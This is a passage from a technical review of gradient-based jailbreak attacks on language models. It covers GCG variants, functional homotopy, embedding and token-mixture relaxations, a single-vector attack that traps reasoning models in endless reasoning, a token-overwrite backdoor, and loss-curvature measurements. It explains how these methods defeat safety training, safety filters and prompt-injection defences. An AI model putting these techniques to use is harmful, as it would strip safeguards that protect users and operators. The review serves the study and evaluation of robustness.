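Wang and colleagues also proved that finding the best input is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast general method for it. Their proof shows that a two-layer network can simulate a 3CNF formula, which is a list of logical conditions, such as "a or b or not c", that must all hold at once. For example, with true as 1 and false as 0, a network could compute max(0, c − a − b), which equals 1 when this condition fails and 0 otherwise. Adding one such term per condition gives a loss that counts the failed conditions, so an input with zero loss satisfies the formula.

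The theorem is "model-agnostic", meaning that it relies on no assumptions about the network. Unless P = NP, it rules out a fast method that works on every possible network, including networks built to encode puzzles. It doesn't show that Llama-2 is hard to attack. An attacker also needs only a loss low enough to get an answer, not the lowest loss possible. So, as Wang and colleagues say, an efficient attack probably has to exploit some structure of the particular problem.

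Functional homotopy relies on the loss varying smoothly with the model's weights, even though the suffix can only change in jumps. The method first fine-tunes the model to comply with harmful requests, saving checkpoints along the way. The search begins on the weakest checkpoint, where almost any suffix works. It then moves to a slightly safer checkpoint, starting from the suffix that worked on the previous one, and continues until it reaches the original model. If two neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same weights, the suffixes that succeed on them should largely overlap.

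The two rows for random swaps in the table above differ only in this use of weakened models, which raised success after 1,000 steps from 47.0% to 76.5% on Llama-3 and from 37.5% to 99.5% on Llama-2. Suffixes that broke Llama-2 therefore existed for nearly every request, but random search from the usual starting point failed to find one for most requests.

Wang and colleagues claim a 20% to 30% improvement over existing methods without saying whether they mean percentage points or relative change. Neither reading fits the table. After 1,000 steps, the gains over GCG are 17.5 points on Llama-3 (about 30% in relative terms) and 36 points on Llama-2 (about 57%). After 500 steps, the gain on Llama-3 is only 1.5 points.

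A different group found the same effect on defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model is supposed to process, such as an email. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on each checkpoint from a defence's training in turn, from the least defended to the most. Success rose from near zero to as much as 100% against one leading defence and 96% against another. It also rose from 0% to 80% with another search algorithm, BEAST, so the benefit isn't specific to GCG. An attacker without the checkpoints can approximate them by blending the weights of the undefended and defended models.

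The near-zero success rates against these defences therefore reflected where the search started. This seriously weakens the case for treating GCG's failure as evidence of robustness.

### When a lower loss does not mean more success

Before Xiao observed a mismatch between the target loss and success, experiments in 2024 had already found that the suffix with the lowest loss was often the wrong one to keep. *AmpleGCG* (2024) plotted the candidates from one attack on Llama-2 and found low-loss suffixes that failed and many higher-loss suffixes that worked, though low-loss suffixes succeeded more often overall. *Don't Say No* (2024) sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps of a 500-step run. The most successful suffix did not have the lowest loss, either over the whole run or at its last step.

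Both papers emphasize the first few tokens of the answer. Suppose one suffix gives the first token of a ten-token target a probability of 0.01 and each later token 0.99, while another gives all ten a probability of 0.5. The mean losses are 0.47 and 0.69, so GCG selects the first suffix, even though the model's answer then has a 99% chance of starting with the wrong token. The later probabilities are calculated as if the model had already begun to comply, so they are of little use if it refuses at once.

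Xiao argues that GCG is also short-sighted, because the swap with the lowest loss now may leave little room for improvement later. TACS, Xiao's alternative, scores each candidate by

(current loss) + β × (loss on the first target tokens) − γ × (estimated improvement available at the next step)

where β and γ are weights. It also penalises candidates that this score favours much more than a simpler reference score does. Both TACS and GCG searched for a single suffix on 20 HarmBench requests and then applied it to 200, with 500 steps and 128 candidates per step. TACS succeeded on 96.0% of requests on Llama-3-8B and 77.8% on Llama-2-7B, while GCG managed 20.5% and 30.8%.

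Correcting GCG's short-sighted search accounts for only part of these large gains. Without the look-ahead term, TACS still reached 80.5% on Llama-3, keeping about 60 of the 75.5 points the full method gained over GCG. A third method, GJO, which mainly loosens the requirement that the answer match a fixed pattern, reached 61.5%. GCG's biggest problem in this experiment seems to have been the loss it minimised, followed by its greedy search.

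*Breadth Beats Depth* introduces BOSS, which splits the search into shorter runs instead of making one run of 500 steps. BOSS makes ten runs of 30 steps from the same starting suffix, picks four of the resulting suffixes, and continues each for 50 steps. It chooses suffixes using the average loss, the average loss over the harder half of the requests, and the share of requests whose loss is below a threshold. On Llama-2, the success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, averaged over three random seeds.

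Xiao and colleagues also tested a version that used the new criteria to decide which runs to continue but chose the final suffix by average loss. It reached only 55.0%. The other 24 points came from choosing the final suffix better, so the search was already finding better suffixes that selection by average loss missed.

These two studies share a first author, so they are not independent. The prompt in *Breadth Beats Depth* also specifies how the model should begin its answer, which makes the attack easier than with a suffix alone. GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B was 17.2% for Ciosek and colleagues, 30.8% in the TACS experiments, 43.7% in *Breadth Beats Depth* and 53.5% for Wang and colleagues after 500 steps, so comparisons within a study are more informative than any of these rates alone.

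In one experiment in *Claudini*, by contrast, the attacked model was a safety filter, and the target was its whole answer, a verdict that a harmful message was safe.

| Method | Loss on the development query | Mean loss on 40 other queries | Success rate on those queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Agent-designed, run 1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
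| Agent-designed, run 2 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

TAO, MAC and I-GCG build on GCG. The loss on the 40 other queries ranks the methods in the same order as their success rates, but the method with the lowest loss on the development query had the lowest success rate. So the target loss can be a good guide to success if it covers the outcome the attacker wants and is measured on the requests that matter. Much of the mismatch between loss and success in jailbreak experiments probably arises because the target is only the start of an answer, or because the search overfits to a few training requests.

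### The same attack at different depths

*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (October 2026) compared loss and success across versions of a model instead of across suffixes. It used 32-layer Llama models with extra exits after layers 15, 18 and 21, which let the model answer early to save computation. The original weights stay fixed, and each exit has a small added module trained to imitate the full model. The paper ran GCG for 150 steps against every exit, on 50 requests from each of two benchmarks.

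Deeper exits gave lower final losses. On Llama-3-8B, the loss at the full model was a third of the loss at layer 15, and success rates on HarmBench were 4%, 12%, 12% and 28% at successively deeper exits. On Llama-2-7B, the losses were closer together, and success rose only from 36% to 44%. Lower loss broadly went with higher success, which fits the 2024 finding that lower-loss suffixes succeed more often on average, even though the suffix with the lowest loss is often not the most successful.

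Llama-3's early exits are worse language models than the full-depth model. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 31% at layer 15 and 62% at full depth. An exit that is bad at continuing text may give any specific opening a low probability, which raises the whole loss surface without changing its shape. The results therefore don't show that the landscape is more rugged at shallow exits. Attack suffixes did little further damage to test scores at most exits, but the exits already differed in ability before the attack.

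### Ruggedness and curvature

A landscape is rugged in token space if searches often reach a suffix that no single swap improves, although much better suffixes exist elsewhere. Several of these results fit that description. Ten short runs from one starting suffix found better attacks than one long run, and starting from a weakened model allowed searches to succeed that otherwise failed. When tuning stopped helping, the AI agents in *Claudini* added ways to escape dead ends, such as changing a few tokens at random after a long period without progress. One of their two best attacks on the safety filter used such a mechanism, though their best method for random strings did not need one.

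Du and colleagues used ruggedness as a defence. Their system, Snare, plants local optima in the token landscape. Attacks on defended models stalled at these optima or produced suffixes containing traceable tokens.

Other claims about ruggedness have weaker evidence. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that GCG succeeds less often on larger models and attributed this to their more complex, less convex loss landscapes, but the larger models might instead have had better safety training. The same paper tested simulated annealing, which deliberately accepts some bad swaps to escape local optima. This should have helped substantially if local optima were the main obstacle, but the benefit was limited under the stricter of the paper's two success measures.

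A search can also stall without being at a local optimum. Suppose that 100 of the 640,000 possible swaps would lower the loss. A random batch of 512 has only about an 8% chance of including any of them, so the search will find no improvement on about 12 steps out of 13. Confirming a local optimum would require testing all 640,000 swaps, the equivalent of 1,250 batches. Wang and colleagues tested every token at a few positions but reported only how well the rankings agreed, not how many swaps lowered the loss.

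Even a confirmed local optimum would say little about curvature. Take a suffix of two tokens, each of which can sit at 0 or 1, with the loss

10(u − v)² + (u + v − 2)²

This loss is a smooth bowl in continuous u and v, with the same curvature everywhere and a single minimum at (1, 1). At (0, 0) the loss is 4. Changing either token alone raises it to 11, while changing both lowers it to 0, so a single-token search that accepts only improvements stops at (0, 0). GCG would escape because it takes the best available swap even if it raises the loss. Although the surface is smooth, the search gets stuck because of where the tokens lie and how they interact.

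None of the experiments in this section measured second derivatives, so they cannot show whether the loss surface is rough or is a smooth bowl with badly placed tokens. One way to separate these explanations is to drop the requirement that the input be text. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) did this for the harmless goal of making models answer in German. On Gemma-2-2B, vectors not restricted to text succeeded on 97% of prompts, well above the rate for a GCG-style search with the same objective.

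## Experiments on continuous attacks and the return to text

Continuous attacks don't require the input to be text while the optimiser is running. They come in two families. An embedding attack changes the input vectors directly, either freely or while keeping them close to where they started. A relaxation replaces each suffix token with a weighted mixture of tokens, lowers the loss by gradient descent on the weights, and pushes each mixture back towards a single token. Both can reach a low target loss quickly, but turning the result into text that still works is harder.

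### Moving the input vectors

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, left the harmful request alone and appended one or more free vectors u to its embeddings. The objective was the usual target loss L, with no constraint on u, and each step was

u ← u − α sign(∇L)

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every coordinate moves by the same amount α. Each step moves all the vectors at once, whereas a GCG step swaps one token.

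The attack needed an average of nine steps to get a compliant opening. Schwinn and colleagues estimated that this was four orders of magnitude faster than comparable discrete attacks. On four open models, the attack succeeded on at least 99.4% of requests, but the measure of success was lenient. They counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, and they tested the attack repeatedly during optimisation, crediting a request if any response passed. In one case, repeated testing raised the success rate from 68.5% to 100%.

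The attacked models still wrote fluent text, and lower losses generally came with more toxic responses. But as in token search, optimising longer could make the attack less effective. Vectors trained on many requests at once performed worse at the last step than at earlier steps, and on Vicuna their final success rate fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as the number of vectors grew.

A more recent method adds nothing to the prompt. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, moved the vectors of the existing prompt, E, and penalised their distance from the originals, E₀:

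minimise L(E) + λ‖E − E₀‖²

The penalty discourages long moves without setting a hard limit. The updates used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each coordinate. Replacing each optimised vector with its nearest token always recovered the original prompt exactly.

A token's cell is the set of points closer to that token than to any other. The model refuses at the token itself, but the attack finds another point in the same cell where it complies. So a model that refuses a text can still comply at points that would round to that text. It is less clear how near those points are to the token, because cells can be large in a space of thousands of dimensions, and Li and colleagues matched vectors to tokens by angle, which ignores changes in length.

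The attacker must be able to feed vectors into the model directly, because anyone who types the unchanged text gets the ordinary embeddings and the ordinary refusal. This requirement qualifies the claim that leaving the text unchanged is a form of stealth.

The table gives success rates in per cent on AdvBench. A response counted only if two language-model judges both called it harmful.

| Model | Prompt vectors moved | Vectors appended | GCG |
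|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 78.7 | 46.2 | 29.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 71.7 | 49.2 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.7 | 18.3 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.6 | 18.1 | 23.5 |

On HarmBench, moving the prompt vectors also beat both alternatives on every model, with rates between 37.5% and 50.0%. But some of the new method's lead comes from retries, since it had up to four passes per request, each with a different target opening, and the other methods had one. After its first pass on AdvBench, the responses contained no refusal phrase for 47.7% of requests on Vicuna and 21.7% on Llama-2, compared with 81.4% and 55.4% for GCG, though it was ahead of GCG on the other two models.

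The refusal-phrase measure is unreliable. By that measure, appended vectors succeeded on 82.7% of requests on Llama-3.2, but the judges counted only 18.1% as successes. The phrase measure counted one attack as a success even though the model answered a request about bombs with a list of baking ingredients. The near-perfect rates from 2024 rest on the same kind of measure, so they probably overstate how often the model gave a harmful answer.

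### Mixtures that have to become tokens

A relaxation gives every token v in the vocabulary a nonnegative weight pᵥ at each suffix position. The weights at each position add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. The set of allowed weights is called the simplex. Each corner of the simplex gives all the weight to one token and so corresponds to that token.

In the earlier one-position example, a token at u had loss (u − 1)². Suppose the only tokens are at 0 and 4. Gradient descent can find a mixture of them with weights 0.75 and 0.25, which sits at u = 1 and has zero loss, but no text corresponds to that mixture. Rounding to the heavier token gives a loss of 1, and the other token has a loss of 9.

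Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, tried to prevent this by keeping the mixtures near the corners throughout. Their objective was the target loss of the mixtures, and each step had three parts:

1. Move the weights down the gradient.
2. Return them to the simplex by subtracting the same amount from every weight and setting negative results to zero. Weights of (0.7, 0.5, −0.1) become (0.6, 0.4, 0).
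3. If the mixture is too spread out, sharpen it. The measure of spread is 1 − Σpᵥ², which is zero for a single token and 0.48 for (0.6, 0.4, 0). A limit of 0.32 would turn these weights into (0.8, 0.2, 0).

After each step, the new method took the token with the largest weight at every position, computed the loss of that text, and kept the text with the lowest loss so far. With 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna, it succeeded on 87% of prompts, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for an older relaxation called GBDA. The 60 seconds is an average over 25 prompts attacked in parallel. At the reported speeds, the new method made about 1,700 steps in that time and GCG only 18. If 18 steps are enough for 83%, Vicuna is again too easy a target for the comparison to be very informative.

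The limit on spread, meant to control the relaxation error, had no clear effect. It reduced the mean loss from 0.085 to 0.078, with standard errors of about 0.01. The procedure narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about ten, but it could still run for many steps without finding a better text. Geisler and colleagues concluded that working text is much harder to find than working mixtures.

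*Exponentiated gradient descent* avoids the projection back to the simplex by multiplying the weights instead of adding to them. In the version that Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, the update is

pᵥ ← pᵥ exp(−η gᵥ) / Z

where gᵥ is the slope of the loss with respect to pᵥ, η sets the step size and Z makes the weights add up to 1. With two tokens at equal weight, slopes of −1 and 1, and η = 1, the new weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The objective adds two terms to the target loss, one based on the entropy of the weights and one equal, up to a constant, to −log of the largest weight. The second term favours single tokens. The entropy term as printed rewards spreading, although in their measurements the two terms together did make the largest weights larger.

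Biswas and colleagues proved that the basic update converges to a critical point of the relaxed loss if the gradient is smooth enough and the steps are small. Their experiments used a version with Adam, which the proof does not cover. Even when the method converges, a critical point among token mixtures is not necessarily near any text with low loss.

Dense-to-sparse optimisation starts with no effective limit on the mixtures and tightens the limit as the attack improves. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, allowed each position about

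S = eᵐ

tokens, where m is the number of target tokens the model still predicts wrongly. Ten wrong predictions allow about 22,000 tokens per position, three allow 20, and none allows only one. Each step moves the weights down the gradient, keeps the S largest, rescales them to add up to 1, and tests the heaviest tokens as text.

On AdvBench this raised success on Llama-2-7B from GCG's 53.8% to 96.2%, with 0.93 times the maximum computation and an average of 11.1 minutes per request instead of 20.6. On Vicuna both methods were above 99%. The adaptive limit mattered a great deal on the more resistant model:

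| Tokens allowed per position | Vicuna | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

The attack had more freedom with three tokens per position than with two, but on Llama-2 none of the inputs it found still worked after conversion back to text.

Hu and colleagues also describe the relaxed landscape as full of poor local minima, and they ran 16 starts in parallel to get around them. Momentum, which lets each step draw on earlier gradients, was essential, and success on Llama-2 fell to 4.0% without it. The gradient at one sparse point seems to be a poor guide unless it is combined with gradients from many earlier steps.

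The relaxation also had trouble making Llama-2 produce an exact string. It succeeded on 32.6% of strings, compared with 41.3% for GCG. A hybrid that ran the relaxation from fewer starts and then refined the best suffix with 100 steps of GCG succeeded on 75.4%, using two-thirds of GCG's computation. Optimizing over token mixtures seems to be a good way to find a promising area, where single-token swaps can then complete the attack.

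Hu and colleagues also argue against setting the weights through a softmax, because a token whose weight has fallen close to zero gets almost no gradient and can hardly recover. Exponentiated gradient descent has a milder form of this problem. A token with one-millionth of a rival's weight needs about 14 steps to catch up, even if the ratio of its weight to the rival's grows by a factor of e at each step. Biswas and colleagues did not use dense-to-sparse optimisation as a baseline, so their results don't show how much this affects performance.

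### Pulling vectors back towards the vocabulary

Regularised relaxation, despite its name, optimises free vectors and not mixtures. Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, added a penalty on the distance between each suffix vector uᵢ and the average token embedding ē:

minimise L(u) + (λ/2) Σᵢ‖uᵢ − ē‖²

They ran gradient descent on this objective and replaced each final vector with the nearest token. They applied the penalty by shrinking the vectors slightly at every step, which is nearly equivalent because ē is close to zero.

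The penalty stops vectors from drifting far from all tokens, but it doesn't steer them to any particular one. It can therefore remove only part of the projection error, which is the distance from a vector to its nearest token. Suppose every token lies at distance 1 from the average. A vector at distance 10 from the average, in a direction unrelated to any token, is about 10.05 from the nearest token. Pulling it in to distance 1 reduces the error to about 1.41, and pulling it to the average still leaves an error of 1.

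The table combines results from Jacob Chacko and colleagues and from Biswas and colleagues because the two teams overlap, used the same 200 requests and reported identical baseline figures. It gives the percentage of requests for which one judge classified the response as harmful and a second model gave it a harm score above 5. The second column shows the results after replacing each vector from Schwinn and colleagues' attack with its nearest token.

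| Model | GCG | Embedding attack, snapped | Projected gradient descent | Exponentiated gradient descent | Regularised relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 13.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 20.5 | 38.0 |
| Vicuna | 25.5 | 19.0 | 29.5 | 31.5 | 63.0 |
| Mistral | 49.5 | 30.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Falcon | 47.5 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 50.5 | 54.5 |
| MPT | 43.0 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 45.5 | 52.0 |

Snapping removes most of the embedding attack's success. The 6% success rate that remains on Llama-2 may not come from the optimisation, since Ciosek and colleagues got 8.1% on that model with random suffixes, though they used a different judge. The higher rates on Mistral, Falcon and MPT are also hard to interpret without a random-suffix control, because these models may comply with some requests anyway.

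GCG's success rate on Llama-2 is a quarter of what Hu and colleagues reported. GCG ran for only 250 steps here, half its usual number, and the judging was stricter. The advantage of the newer methods shrinks when the harm score must exceed 10. At that threshold, exponentiated gradient descent falls slightly behind GCG on MPT (39% against 42%), and regularised relaxation only ties with GCG on MPT and Falcon. The results for projected gradient descent come from a reimplementation, since Geisler and colleagues had not released their code. Projected gradient descent beat GCG on Vicuna, as in the original paper, but lost to it on the other four models.

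Speed is a clearer advantage. Jacob Chacko and colleagues report that regularised relaxation was nearly two orders of magnitude faster than GCG. Exponentiated gradient descent was the fastest for a fixed number of steps in its own comparison of four methods. Continuous attacks are faster because a GCG step tests hundreds of suffixes, while a continuous step needs one forward and one backward pass, plus another forward pass if the attacker tests the text.

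The penalty explains more of the gains from regularised relaxation on Vicuna than on Llama-2. On Vicuna, the method's success rate was 19.5% without the penalty, about the same as for the snapped embedding attack, and 58.5% with a stronger penalty than in the main experiment. On Llama-2, it was 33% without the penalty and 40.5% with it. Most of the method's lead over the snapped embedding attack on Llama-2 must therefore come from something else, such as the optimiser, the added noise or the changing step size.

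### A single vector that does not survive as text

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of the return to text in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*. They attacked models that write out their reasoning before they answer, aiming to keep them reasoning until they ran out of space rather than to jailbreak them.

They placed one free vector in front of a maths problem and its worked solution. At each punctuation mark that ended a step of the solution, they computed the average probability that the model would continue with a word of hesitation, such as "Wait" or "But". They optimised the vector on 20 problems to maximise this probability, leaving the model's weights fixed. On 50 other problems, the 8-billion-parameter model R1-Llama wrote 921 tokens on average without the vector and hit the 4,000-token limit 2% of the time. With the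 vector, it hit the limit every time.

Replacing the vector with the nearest token undid the attack, and the loss typically went back to where it had been before optimisation. Zhang and colleagues then looked at the surroundings of the solution. They trained two vectors, e₁ and e₂, from different random seeds and measured the loss along the line between them:

e(a) = (1 − a)e₁ + a e₂, for a from 0 to 1

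The loss was low and fairly stable near both ends of the line between the two solutions. When each point on the line was projected to its nearest token, the loss was high everywhere, including at the ends. The paper concludes that the projection error is larger than the change the attack can tolerate. It also suggests that the two solutions share one connected low-loss region, but low loss near the ends is equally consistent with two separate regions.

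If the tolerated region is too small, enlarging it should help. One experiment tested this by adding Gaussian noise to the vector at every training step, which forces the optimiser to find a solution that works throughout a neighbourhood. Training still converged with noise of standard deviation 0.2 per coordinate, ten times the spread of the model's embedding values, but the attack failed after snapping at every noise level.

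This result is difficult to explain by distance alone. In 4,096 dimensions, noise of that size has a length of about 0.2 × √4,096 = 12.8, while a typical token embedding has a length of about 1.3. The optimised vector may have moved even further than the noise from the vocabulary. Another possible explanation is that noise does much less damage than a snap of the same length. Suppose the attack works whenever the vector has a large enough component along one direction, and the vector has length 2 in that direction. The noise changes this component by only about 0.2, since nearly all of its length lies in other directions, so the attack still works. Snapping to a token at right angles moves the vector by only about 2.4, less than a fifth of the noise's length, but removes the component completely, so the attack fails.

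Noise therefore measures tolerance to average changes, which the theory section linked to the trace of the Hessian, but snapping to the nearest token is not an average change. Zhang and colleagues inferred the size of the projection error from the jump in loss. Measuring the distance to the nearest token and the loss along the straight line to it would help separate the two explanations.

Their other repairs failed too. They snapped the vector to a token every 300 steps and then resumed optimisation, hoping it would settle near the vocabulary. The loss jumped at each snap and then recovered, but the jumps did not shrink. Changing the measure of distance, reducing the number of dimensions before snapping, and using ten vectors instead of one did not solve the problem.

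The only text counterparts of the one-vector attack are single tokens, and perhaps no token in the vocabulary makes a model reason forever. Trying every token would settle this with far less compute than most of the token searches described earlier. The failure with ten vectors is better evidence of a real obstacle to turning the attack into text, since there are far too many possible ten-token texts to check.

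Zhang and colleagues eventually abandoned ordinary text. They overwrote the embedding of a rarely used token with the optimised vector, so that typing this token triggers the attack. The attack succeeded every time on four models and three sets of maths problems. But this is a backdoor, which requires the attacker to alter the model before the victim downloads it.

This attack supports only limited conclusions about jailbreaks because its goal is different. A jailbreak has to change how the answer begins, while this attack has to influence the model thousands of tokens later. Dense-to-sparse optimisation, however, did turn mixtures of tokens at 20 positions into working jailbreaks, by tightening the constraint gradually instead of snapping the mixtures to single tokens at the end.

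### More dimensions, and inputs no text can produce

An attacker choosing a suffix token for Llama-2 has 32,000 options, or about 15 bits of information. An attacker who can set the vector at that position directly controls 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) tested whether an attacker's control over the output grows with the number of bits the attacker can set.

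Fort changed the vectors of the first few tokens, just after the embedding layer, and asked how long a continuation the attacker could dictate token by token. The models had between 33 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The longest continuation followed a simple law:

t = κ f a / n

Here a is the number of token positions under attack, f is the fraction of each vector the attacker may change, and n is the number of different prompts that the same change must work on. The constant κ depends on the model and grows with d, the length of its vectors. The ratio d/κ is the number of dimensions the attacker must control to dictate one token, and it stays between about 16 and 25. The length of the dictated continuation is proportional to both a and f.

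In a 70-million-parameter model, an attack had to replace about eight input tokens, or control 1/24 of one token's vector, for each output token it dictated. That is a 192-fold difference in positions, but the difference in bits is much smaller. Eight tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry about 125 bits, and 1/24 of a vector with 512 numbers carries about 341 if each number counts for 16 bits. Fort doubts that the model uses all 16 bits and estimates that the two kinds of attack are within a factor of two of each other. On this evidence, continuous attacks are stronger mainly because they control more bits, not because each bit has more effect.

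The same rate roughly fits the random-string task in *Claudini*. A 15-token suffix should be able to make the model output about two arbitrary tokens, and the task required ten, so it is unsurprising that GCG's loss stayed high.

A jailbreak needs much less control than forcing arbitrary text. Forcing ten arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 150 bits, but making a ten-token compliant opening nearly certain takes only about 14 bits if the model already gives it a probability of one in 22,000. At eight input bits per output bit, a suffix of about eight tokens would be enough. This is only a rough guide, because Fort's models were small and were not tested on overcoming refusals, but it suggests that the usual 20-token suffix is longer than necessary.

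Adding free vectors lowers the target loss more reliably than it advances the attacker's real aim. In Schwinn and colleagues' experiments, attacks with more free vectors sometimes succeeded less often, probably because the optimiser can find vectors that produce the target opening but don't carry over to the rest of the answer or to other requests.

Images give an attacker similar freedom without direct access to the embeddings. A multimodal model converts an image into vectors that it processes alongside the token embeddings, and these vectors need not match any text. Shortly before GCG appeared, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compared text and image attacks in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. An attack succeeded if the model produced a chosen toxic phrase. When up to 30 text tokens could be changed, a discrete search called ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time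 on Vicuna, and the relaxation GBDA at most 1%. On GPT-2, which has no safety training, their best rates were 84% and 16% respectively. Optimised images, by contrast, easily made multimodal models produce harmful text. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* later used a single image for many requests, with success rates of up to 96%.

Carlini and colleagues constructed cases in which they knew from brute force that a working adversarial text existed, and the text attacks still missed it. The attacks' failure was therefore not evidence that safety training works. They conjectured that better text attacks would achieve the same level of control as image attacks. A month later, GCG's results on Vicuna largely confirmed this.

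### What success and failure prove

For a fixed number of suffix positions, every text is also a mixture, and every mixture is also a set of vectors. The lowest possible losses therefore satisfy

lowest loss over vectors ≤ lowest loss over mixtures ≤ lowest loss over texts

If even the best set of vectors leaves the target loss high, no suffix of that length can make the target opening likely. A low loss over vectors doesn't show that any text suffix would work, because the minimum over vectors is only a lower bound on the minimum over text. A failed embedding attack may therefore be stronger evidence of robustness than a failed GCG attack, provided that the optimiser came close to the true minimum. This doesn't apply to attacks that keep the vectors near the original prompt, since they exclude most other texts.

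Embedding attacks often reach a compliant opening from an arbitrary start within nine gradient steps. This would be surprising if the loss surface were full of poor local minima, so much of the difficulty of token search probably comes from where the tokens lie rather than from a rough surface. This evidence about the surface's shape is indirect, because none of these experiments measured curvature.

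| | Discrete search | Relaxation | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Gradients to find the suffix with GCG; only text input to use it | Gradients to find the suffix; only text input to use it | Gradients to find the vectors, and a way to feed them into the model |
| Cost | Hundreds of forward passes per step; 20.6 minutes per request on Llama-2 for Hu and colleagues | About three passes per step, over up to thousands of steps; 11.1 minutes in the same test | One forward and one backward pass per step; nine steps on average for Schwinn and colleagues |
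| Valid as text | Always | Only after conversion, which may destroy the attack | Generally not; snapping to tokens usually destroys the attack |
| What success proves | A text exists that makes the model comply | The same, if the final tokens work; otherwise only that a mixture works | The model can still produce the answer, and its refusal fails somewhere in embedding space; a working text may or may not exist |

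## Measurements of curvature during an attack

The optimiser experiments record where a search ends up, so the shape of the loss surface has to be inferred. Walter and colleagues measured relative sharpness at each step of an attack, first on image classifiers and then on three chat models. They also kept the image attacks running after the label had flipped, which most attackers have no reason to do. Relative sharpness is curvature in weight space, but the weights stay fixed during an attack, and only the input at which the curvature is computed changes from step to step.

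### From a clean image to a confident mistake

Walter and colleagues trained four standard networks (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. They attacked the test images with ten steps of PGD, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, which is enough to reduce accuracy to about zero. They computed the loss on the true label and the relative sharpness at each step, and scaled each network's average sharpness to lie between 0 and 1.

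In all four networks on CIFAR-10, sharpness peaked around step 3 and then fell close to zero, while the loss kept rising until it levelled off. On CIFAR-100, the clean images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attacks again ended in very flat ones. This final flat region is the uncanny valley, and the peak in sharpness before it marks the decision boundary, where the model is least sure of its answer.

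A single step of the attack, which amounts to an older and weaker method, often landed in the sharp region instead. The later version of the study gives a step size of 2/255, so a pixel can reach its limit by the fourth step. From then on, the attack can make the model more confident in its mistake without increasing the image's distance from the original, measured by the largest change to any pixel.

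A low value at one point is weak evidence about the points around it. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (October 2026) proves that a classifier can have as large a margin and as small a loss as one likes at a point while its scores change arbitrarily fast right beside it. This result limits what confidence can guarantee but does not describe real networks, and the predicted class need not change when the scores change quickly. In slides on the work, Walter and colleagues report that they sampled the neighbourhood of finished adversarial images and found a sharpness of about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1, so the valley seems to have some width.

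Walter and colleagues also checked whether the pattern was limited to the last layer. On 500 images, they estimated the same measure in four earlier layers of the WideResNet, using random vectors to approximate the trace of the Hessian. Sharpness rose and fell in all four, which supports using the last layer as a summary for image networks. However, their language-model measurements cover only the last layer, and the theoretical argument for ignoring the other layers fails for transformers.

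### What adversarial training changes

Walter and colleagues next trained WideResNets on attacked images, with attack limits between 1/255 and 8/255, and compared them with an ordinary network. They attacked all the networks with 20 steps of PGD and a limit of 12/255.

Networks trained with perturbation limits below 4/255 behaved much like the ordinary network, except that sharpness began to fall later in the attack. The delay was longer at 4/255 and 5/255. Above 5/255, the attacked images stayed in sharp regions until the attack ended. Walter and colleagues then raised the attack to 50 steps and a limit of 24/255, and the attacked images reached flat regions on the more robust networks too. The same happened on CIFAR-100.

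Adversarial training therefore moved the valley further from the clean images without removing it. But a limit of 24/255 is about 9% of the pixel range and three times the largest change used to train any of the networks, so the experiment shows failure well outside the region that training was meant to protect.

The more robust networks were also sharper near the images, which seems to conflict with work that treats flatness as a sign of robustness. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (January 2026), for example, plots the loss around a CIFAR-10 image on a 50 × 50 grid of pixel changes, with one axis along the gradient and the other in a random direction, and interprets a flatter surface as a sign of a more robust model. But this plot shows flatness in input space, which can differ from relative sharpness. Adversarially trained networks tend to make less confident predictions,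 and such a network can have a loss that changes slowly with the pixels and still have high relative sharpness.

### Three chat models under GCG

The language-model experiment used Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. Walter and colleagues ran GCG for 100 steps, a fifth of the usual number. At each step they tested 1,024 candidates drawn from the 256 best-ranked tokens per position. To save time, they used only the first 100 requests of Zou and colleagues' benchmark. They report the target loss and what they call the average relative sharpness per token.

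On Vicuna, sharpness rose, then slowly fell. Guanaco showed the same pattern less clearly, and on Llama-2 the attacks stayed in comparatively sharp regions. For each model, Walter and colleagues also found individual attacks during which sharpness first rose and then fell. They concluded that language models have uncanny valleys too, and that stronger attacks would uncover them.

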